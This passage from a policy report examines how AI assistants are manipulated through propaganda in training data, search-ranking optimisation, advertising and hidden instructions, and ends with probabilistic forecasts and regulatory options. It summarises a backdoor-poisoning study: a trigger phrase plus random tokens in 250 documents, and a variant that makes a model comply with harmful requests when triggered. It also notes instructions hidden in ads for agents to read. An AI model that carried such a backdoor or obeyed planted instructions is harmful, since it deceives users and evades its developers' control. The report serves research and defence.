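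The language of the question also affects which sources assistants cite. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from four assistants. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6 per cent of the time, compared with 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. The Pravda network supplied only 1 per cent of those citations, and most of the rest came from openly Russian state media and institutions. Data voids can't explain this, because the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects. The answers were generally accurate, but they rarely told readers that a source belonged to a state. Established state broadcasters were evidently far more useful than networks of empty websites for reaching Russian-speaking voters in Latvia.

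### Inside Common Crawl

DFRLab examined training data more directly, finding 37 articles from the main English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a map of its pages, which makes them easy for software to collect. Even if all 40,000 were in a single monthly Common Crawl release, they would make up about 1 page in 50,000.

A page in the archive must still pass a developer's filters, and the model must then learn something from it. To look for signs of such learning, DFRLab used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open-weight model without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. It continues whatever text it receives. The researchers gave it the opening of a known article and checked whether it could supply the rest.

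| Material | In Common Crawl? | Could the model continue it? |
|---|---|---|
| A 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, on alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies | Almost word for word |
| A site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| News sites run by Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms | Only empty pages in those checked | No |
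| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, from the same Glassbridge network | Yes | Almost word for word |
| The Pravda network | About 40,000 English-language pages | Not testable |

Common Crawl missed the text of Glassbridge's news articles because it appears only after a browser runs a program on the page, which Common Crawl's software doesn't do. Doppelgänger got its pages into the archive, but either Meta's filters removed them or they appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to memorise them. Most Pravda articles appeared after December 2023, when the model's training data ends, so the test can't show whether any model has learned from them. DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised" is therefore fair for the RT article but unproven for the Pravda network.

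A model can also memorise a text without treating its claims as true. A model that can recite RT's article from its first sentence might still call the story false when a user asks about it, because its training data also included articles that debunk it. Conversely, a model may learn a claim from many differently worded texts without being able to recite any of them.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

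DFRLab also cites *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which many people treat as proof that poisoning a model is easy. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was a model that produced gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. Researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor.

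The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which for that model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

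In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. The model complied with harmful requests only when the trigger was present.

But planting a backdoor is much easier than changing what a model says about a topic. The trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training text, so no genuine document contradicts the planted link between the phrase and gibberish. A claim that Zelensky stole military aid has to compete with everything else in the training text about him. So although 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, the 40,000 Pravda articles are not 160 times what a manipulator needs. A backdoor also affects only people who type the trigger, while a propagandist wants to reach people who ask ordinary questions.

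The attack may not survive in a finished product. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor lasts through the training that turns a model into an assistant. A different backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, slowly weakened when they trained the model further on clean text. Models of 13 billion parameters are also small by current standards, although the pattern gives no reason to expect larger ones to be safer.

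Some false claims may behave more like triggers. If a manipulator invents a scandal about a village nobody else has written about, no other text contradicts it, and a few hundred documents might be enough for a model to learn the claim. None of these studies tested this.

### State media and a model's opinions

The best evidence that bulk text can change a model's opinions comes from China. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues compared the Chinese part of the CulturaX training dataset with news scripted by the Communist Party's Publicity Department and articles from an official study app. Long passages matched in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the total. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged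 from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copies.

Waight and colleagues then took Llama 2, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters and little Chinese in its training data, and trained it further on the scripted news. After training on 6,400 articles, its answers about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no change. When asked in Chinese, the original model described China as an autocracy. After 64,000 articles, the retrained model answered that it was not. Training on ordinary Chinese web text also shifted the answers, but less.

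This experiment was likely to show a large effect because the scripted articles came last in training, with little other Chinese text to dilute them. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well it imitates the training of a commercial model, so they put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and English. Research assistants judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time on questions unrelated to China. Across 37 other countries, models also tended to answer more favourably about a government in its country's language if the press there was less free. Each of these results could have another cause, such as patriotic writing that no official ordered, but that would not explain why scripted news shifted Llama 2's answers more than other state-controlled news on the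 same events.

Waight and colleagues believe the influence so far has been unintentional. Chinese officials were addressing Chinese newspaper readers, and AI developers later collected the text. Commercial newspapers also printed the government's scripts, which deceived some readers about the source, but no one needed to deceive a developer.

Other languages may be even more exposed. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that state media account for as much as 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur text in FineWeb. Newer models also complete memorised passages of Chinese state media more often than older ones, according to Solomon Messing, a co-author of the *Nature* study. But they also complete more passages of ordinary web text, so they may just memorise more of everything.

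### What developers do about it

Companies can fix the search side fairly easily. In Greene and Shapiro's test, Google's Gemini never cited a Kremlin domain, and Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin claims it presented. NewsGuard objects that blocking Pravda's sites achieves little, because the network keeps adding new ones and copies its stories from elsewhere. The network does both, but a new domain has no reputation, and openly Russian state media are easier to identify.

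Companies disclose much less about training data. In July 2026 the think tank Demos reported on 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), Mistral replied that it takes disinformation extremely seriously, and OpenAI said it filters harmful content and works to detect covert influence campaigns. In the replies as reported there, neither company explained what it removes before training.

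Tilde did explain its filtering. EU sanctions oblige it to exclude certain Russian outlets, and it removed the Pravda network along with them. Bergmanis and colleagues still found a good deal of pro-Kremlin material in what was left. They used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 topics, then deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5 per cent of the documents. They reasoned that the Russian-language web is bound to be one-sided on such subjects because Russians who publicly oppose the war can face up to 15 years in prison.

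That is a fair argument, but the filter selected text by subject, regardless of opinion. It presumably also deleted views the law suppresses, such as those in anti-war forum posts and the work of exiled Russian journalists. Bergmanis and colleagues accept that they may have lost some of the public discussion on forums. They have not yet tested whether the filter changed the model's output about Russia.

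## Forecasts for AI assistants, and what would prove them wrong

The histories of wire services, broadcasting, search and social feeds are a reasonable guide to what manipulators will try next. But assistants differ from all four in ways that change how difficult and rewarding manipulation is, and some of those differences help the defenders.

### What is new about assistants

A search engine shows ten links, and a reader who distrusts one can click on another. An assistant usually gives a single answer drawn from a handful of pages. If it passes the top five search results to the model, a page that rises from sixth place to fifth goes from having no influence on the answer to supplying a fifth of the evidence. The same rise on a list of links would bring only a few more clicks. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, warn that such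 a jump can redirect many people at once, because they all depend on the same system. This mostly favours manipulators, although a model that reads five pages may drop a claim that the other four contradict.

Only the user sees an assistant's answer, and the next person who asks may get a different one. Wen and colleagues put 30 questions, and reworded versions of them, to seven OpenAI and Google models. For every question, rewording changed the set of websites the Google models cited, though some of that may be ordinary variation between runs. This variation makes rare problems hard to find. If a planted brand appears in 5 per cent of answers, an auditor has to ask about 59 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, or 299 times if it appears in 1 per cent.

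Emulex found out about the forged release within an hour because everyone could read it. A company that an assistant wrongly calls unsafe may never find out, because only the company that runs the assistant can see all its answers. Manipulators can't see other people's answers either, but they can subscribe to GEO firms such as Profound and AirOps, which query the assistants repeatedly and report where their clients appear. Secrecy therefore hurts victims and outside auditors more than it hurts manipulators.

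Language models can interpret text, which is the difference that most favours defenders. PageRank counted the links to a page but couldn't detect whether the page made sense. A model can detect that a product's description contradicts its specifications, or look for a second source, though ChatGPT's rankings of rewritten product pages showed that it doesn't always do so. Interpreting text also creates a new weakness, because a sales pitch can influence the model's answers.

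An assistant that can pay bills or forward files offers manipulators a bigger reward than one that only answers questions, but its actions leave evidence. People notice missing money, and ordinary software can block a payment to an unknown account, whereas hardly anyone notices a slightly wrong hotel recommendation. In the cost model, V goes up, but so does q, the chance of punishment.

Manipulators now use AI to write texts and to test them against a model many times before publishing. Defenders use it to inspect far more material than people could, without the fatigue that made Axelsson's operators stop believing their alarms. Which side gains probably depends on who can afford more computing. OpenAI can outspend almost any manipulator, as it did when it built an automated attacker to train against. But assistants also read Reddit forums, whose volunteer moderators can't outspend manipulators.

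### Advertising in assistants

Companies can also pay the assistant's owner. In February 2026 OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to American adults on its free plan and its low-cost Go plan. By 21 October the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the business was earning at a rate of $3 billion a year after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holidays. The higher figure extrapolates a seasonal peak to a full year, but even the lower one is large for a business less than a year old.

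EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI chooses and presents ads without using the system that writes ChatGPT's answers. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for ads that match. A language model then selects candidates. Further checks remove ads that are irrelevant, break the rules or have used up their budget, and an auction decides which ad appears and at what price. The ad appears below the answer, with a neutral introduction written by another model.

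OpenAI promises that ads don't influence answers, and it doesn't show advertisers anyone's chats. Ads and answers run on separate systems, which makes the promise believable, but outsiders can't inspect those systems. A researcher could test the promise by recording how often ChatGPT recommends a set of brands before and after some of them start advertising, and comparing the change with that for brands that never advertise.

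OpenAI has already changed other parts of its ad policy. In February it said in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that if several advertisers matched a chat, the most relevant would appear first. Advertisers' bids now count as well, according to the company's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*. In August OpenAI began to accept some health and finance advertisers, and Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four rule changes since March. The company still bans political ads and keeps all ads out of conversations about health, mental health and politics.

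Ad labels protect users less in two newer features. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents in September 2026. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors, and may extend their trust in ChatGPT to that agent. Users can also share an ad with ChatGPT and ask about it. OpenAI says advertisers have no influence over these replies, but the model reads the ad, and a dishonest advertiser could try to hide an instruction in it.

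Google has gone further in mixing ads with answers. It sells ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, and in October 2026 it extended them to ten more countries, including India, Australia and Canada. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that AI Mode searches are on average three times as long as traditional ones, which gives Google more information for matching ads to people. Google promises to label the ads "Sponsored" and says people click on them about as often as on ordinary product results. That could mean the ads are useful, or that people overlook the label.

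American users may also see ads after follow-up questions. Advertisers there can't opt out, and Google doesn't report which turn of the conversation an ad followed (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question*). One answer in November contained four paid placements (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*). Two weeks earlier, Google had said that AI Mode earns less, presumably than ordinary search, so it has a reason to add more ads. It is also preparing to put ads in the Gemini app, where it plans to use conversations to work out when someone wants to buy something (Adegbola, 2026, *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app*).

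Users could easily miss that some of these formats are ads. *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) describes ads that look like normal AI Mode text, with the label above them. In October Google tested product lists that seemed to mix paid and unpaid items under headings such as "Sponsored" and "All products". Schwartz, whose job is to follow Google's search pages, wrote in *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products* (2026) that he couldn't tell from the screenshots whether the items under "All products" were ads. Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* calls ChatGPT's ads "barely-distinguished placements".

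Honest sellers can now reach users through labelled ads in assistants, but this probably won't stop many manipulators from planting text, because a planted mention, unlike a labelled ad, looks like independent advice. Wen and colleagues expect firms that hide their motives to do better than those that advertise openly, which would push other firms to hide theirs too.

### Who has to disclose what

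The main American rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices and so requires clear labels such as "Ad" or "Sponsored" on paid advertisements. That plainly covers a placement bought from OpenAI. It is harder to apply when a shoe company pays a generative engine optimization (GEO) vendor, the vendor publishes an article and an assistant repeats it. The company and the vendor know about the payment, but the assistant's owner usually doesn't. The 1960 payola law required people to pass on what they knew about such payments, but a blog has no comparable duty to tell the assistant's owner.

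In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement about chatbots, aimed at the companies that develop them. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports the agency's view that companies may be breaking Section 5 if their chatbots' answers reflect "ideological objectives". *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that developers could also be at risk if they change a model's answers to comply with state laws without clearly telling users.

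The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) reports that the FTC proposed limits on television ads for sugary food during children's programmes in 1978, and Congress responded by cutting back the agency's powers.

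The proposal concerns what developers do to their own models, so it would not stop outsiders from planting text. Its reasoning is that steering answers without telling users deceives them. That would apply better to secret payments than to politics, because a court can establish whether a payment was made without deciding which answer was true.

### The case for labels, explanations and audits

Wen and colleagues want assistants to label an answer when a source behind it has a commercial tie, so that users don't have to find the notice on a linked page. They accept that a test that catches more sponsored sources also flags more honest ones, and that people tend to trust labelled text less even when it is accurate. They would therefore label only when the evidence leaves little doubt, such as an affiliate code in a link or the "sponsored" tag that Google asks publishers to use. They would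 also test the wording on users and add a note that a commercial tie doesn't make a claim wrong.

A label this cautious would mainly apply to publishers who already disclose their commercial ties. If an assistant relies on ten sources with such ties and only three carry the tag, the label would mark only the three publishers who followed the rules. That would strengthen the incentive to hide ties, which Wen and colleagues describe. Most of the protection would have to come from their other remedy, ranking covert sources lower or excluding them, and that requires somebody to discover the hidden ties.

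They also ask for contestability, meaning that people affected by a recommendation can learn how the system made it and challenge it. An assistant could have a "Why this answer" panel and a button that shows what a second, independent search would have found. Wen and colleagues argue that links to sources, which sceptics consider sufficient, show only the pages that got through the filter, so users can't object to the exclusion of pages they never see.

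Few users would press the button, since few regularly click through to the original source now. A competitor or a journalist might, and that could be enough. One specialist working for a reporter uncovered J.C. Penney's links.

Wen and colleagues also want regulators to require an outline of how each assistant decides which sources are eligible and which ones to cite. Klonick and DiResta describe an earlier case that illustrates the need. Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations dropped from about 10 per cent to about 2 per cent in September 2025, and Reddit's share price fell by more than 10 per cent. OpenAI didn't explain the drop in citations, and outsiders took weeks to suggest that Google might have caused it by no longer letting automated tools request 100 search results at once. The analytics company Semrush doubted that this could account for the whole drop. An outline might have settled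 the question, but it would also have shown manipulators which sources still counted.

The most practical proposal is the outside audit. Auditors would choose questions by topic and purpose, ask several assistants those questions every day for two weeks and then once a week, and log the answers and citations. They could then calculate how often each site appears, how prominently and for how long. Wen and colleagues estimate the cost at $50 to $300 using AI companies' APIs. But a consumer's assistant may draw on memory and past chats, which an API won't reproduce. Auditors could also see from the logs that a brand suddenly appears everywhere, but not who paid for it.

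Academic research has mostly tested GEO under easier conditions than commercial GEO firms, which measure their results on the live products. Four of the five GEO studies that Wen and colleagues compare ran entirely offline, and the fifth tested live assistants only on websites its researchers had set up.

### What other people expect

Other forecasters have mostly predicted a direction without a date. Virji (2026), in *The Grounding Wars Are Coming*, expects people seeking visibility in AI answers to develop their own "black-hat playbook" ("black hat" is the search industry's term for methods that break the rules). Wen and colleagues expect promotion to become more covert, and people to trust assistants less when they discover it.

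Sceptics argue that better systems will shrink the problem, and Wen and colleagues treat this argument fairly. Self-RAG trains a model to search only when it needs to and to evaluate what it finds before using it. Oreo reorganises the retrieved text and removes noise before the model writes. If junk seldom reaches the model, manipulators no longer gain from planting it, and regulators have less need for labels that often don't work as intended.

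Wen and colleagues reply that commercial promotion often uses accurate material that breaks no rules, so a filter that looks for errors will let it through. That seems right, but a user who buys a decent shoe because of an accurate, well-placed article is harmed less than one who buys a product that doesn't exist. Sceptics can also point out that the old search spam almost never works on assistants and that newer models resist hidden instructions much better. Email is the closest precedent for their view, although its filters worked much less well against targeted fraud than against bulk spam.

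### Eight forecasts

The probabilities below are judgements made for this report. Each covers tests run or events that happen by the end of the year shown. "Leading assistants" means the three with the most users outside China. Forecasts given a 70 per cent probability should fail about three times in ten, so the full set is a better test of these judgements than any single forecast.

| Forecast | End of 2027 | End of 2030 | What would refute it |
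|---|---|---|---|
| More of the planted pages that leading assistants cite are on established publishers' sites than on platforms open to anyone | 60% | 70% | Open platforms host as many or more |
| Small independent sites lose at least a quarter of their share of citations | 55% | 60% | A smaller loss, or a gain |
| Hidden commercial promotion reaches at least five times as many answers as hidden state propaganda | 85% | 75% | A ratio below five |
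| One planted page gets its claim into at least 25% of answers on subjects nobody else covers, but under 5% on common purchases | 70% | 45% | Either rate outside its range |
| At least one leading assistant still strongly favours pages rewritten to please it | 80% | 50% | None puts the rewritten page first twice as often as chance would |
| Most hidden instructions seek a recommendation, but agents' actions cause at least 90% of the recorded losses | 65% | 45% | Most seek an action, or biased answers cause over 10% of losses |
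| No US federal rule makes assistants disclose commercial ties behind their sources | 95% | 70% | Such a rule becomes final |
| Manipulation of an assistant causes a loss of $10 million or more before the US or EU adopts a rule written against it | 25% | 60% | The rule comes first, or neither has happened |

### Editable pages, rented names and small sites

ChatGPT has sharply cut its use of Reddit at least twice, and whatever the reason, comments planted there are now less useful to manipulators. When comments stop working, the next easiest signal to exploit is probably a well-known publisher's name, which a manipulator can use through a sponsored section, a guest article or a page of press releases. Search spammers also turned to publishers' names once Google discounted their links.

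A study could test this forecast by tracing at least 100 planted pages that leading assistants cite and sorting them by who controls each site, excluding sites the manipulators own. The best evidence against the forecast comes from China, where vendors were still getting results from open article platforms seven months after the government began its campaign against them. The forecast could also fail if leading assistants learn to skip sponsored sections.

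If assistants defend themselves by favouring well-known names, small sites will lose out, as new ones did under TrustRank. To measure the loss, someone would have to list 500 small sites in January 2027, each with a named owner and its own tests or reporting, and track their share of citations for a fixed set of questions. Sites that close would count as losses. The probability that their share falls is only a little above half, because a model that can read might recognise a careful air-purifier test on an unknown site, which a link count could not do. Their share might also fall for other reasons, such as owners blocking AI companies' software.

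### Sellers, states and rare questions

Companies will probably manipulate AI assistants' answers covertly more often than governments will. A seller earns money from each answer that changes and can pay a generative engine optimization (GEO) firm to measure the change, while a government's contractor may have no such incentive. Commercial spam also dominated search, and few of the state-run networks of fake accounts that investigators have measured attracted much attention. To test the forecast, researchers could take 10,000 real user questions, trace the sources behind the answers, and count how many hide ties to companies and how many to governments. Openly state-owned broadcasters don't count, although they may influence more answers than the covert networks.

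The forecast is most likely to fail during a war or a close election, when governments have more to gain from influencing an assistant's answers. It may also become harder to score, because a state that hires an ordinary GEO vendor will look like any other client.

The rare-question forecast is based on data voids. If only one page mentions a village scandal, an assistant can't find a second source, however well it reads. Researchers could plant 50 harmless invented claims of each kind on new websites, as Germain did with his hot-dog title, ask each assistant about every claim 20 times, and then take the pages down.

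The figure falls to 45 per cent by 2030 because assistants may learn to point out claims that have a single source, or to omit them. Omitting them would also hide true stories that only one local newspaper has covered.

### A test for better models

Kong and colleagues' live experiment is the fairest test of the sceptics' view, because the rewritten pages described the same products as the originals. On three assistants, the page rewritten with the best method ranked first at least 66 per cent of the time. The forecast requires only 33 per cent, which is twice the rate expected by chance with six versions. Claude usually ranked such pages last, which suggests that training can remove the preference. Most leading assistants may well have lost it by 2030, but the forecast would still be correct if one of them kept it.

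The test must use the best rewriting method available at the time, because companies will train their models against the methods of 2026, and success against those alone would be weak evidence. If leading assistants pass the updated test in 2027, the sceptics will have been right sooner than expected, and most of the case for labelling accurate commercial material will depend on fairness instead of harm.

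### Agents and the first large loss

Hidden instructions are easy to write, and companies will probably keep putting them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons to get recommended. Agents offer larger rewards to fewer, more skilled attackers, so manipulation of AI assistants should divide as it does in email, into mass advertising and a few expensive frauds.

Security firms' scans of web pages and emails can measure the attempts. Public records can provide data on the losses. One example is the OECD's AI incident monitor, which Wen and colleagues cite for a Chinese case of planted recommendations. These records will miss most biased answers, which favours the forecast, so the bar is set at 90 per cent. By 2030, so many assistants may be able to spend money that most attempts will aim at actions, which would refute the first half of the forecast.

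A large loss would probably bring the strictest defences, as when Internet Wire promised tighter checks after the Emulex hoax. For the $10 million forecast, a court, a regulator or the victim's accounts must document the loss, and it must come from one operation that begins in 2027 or later.

There is a 65 per cent chance that neither the loss nor the rule will have arrived by the end of 2027, and a 10 per cent chance that the rule will have come first. For the end of 2030, both chances are 20 per cent. AI companies can delay the loss by requiring fixed limits on payments. If the rule came first, that would be stronger evidence against the historical pattern than four years with neither, because legislators would have acted on a warning.

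### Disclosure law

Legislators will probably take years to act on hidden promotion in AI answers, as they did with payola, because the people it misleads don't know about it. For this forecast, a disclosure law is a binding rule from Congress or the FTC that explicitly covers AI-generated answers, including both ads sold by the assistant's owner and payments that influenced the sources.

The FTC may not think it needs a new rule. It could sue a GEO vendor or its client under Section 5 for passing off paid articles as independent. This reference puts the chance of such a case over AI answers at 20 per cent by the end of 2027 and 55 per cent by the end of 2030. A successful case would make a new rule seem less urgent, but it would cover only the payments that investigators found.
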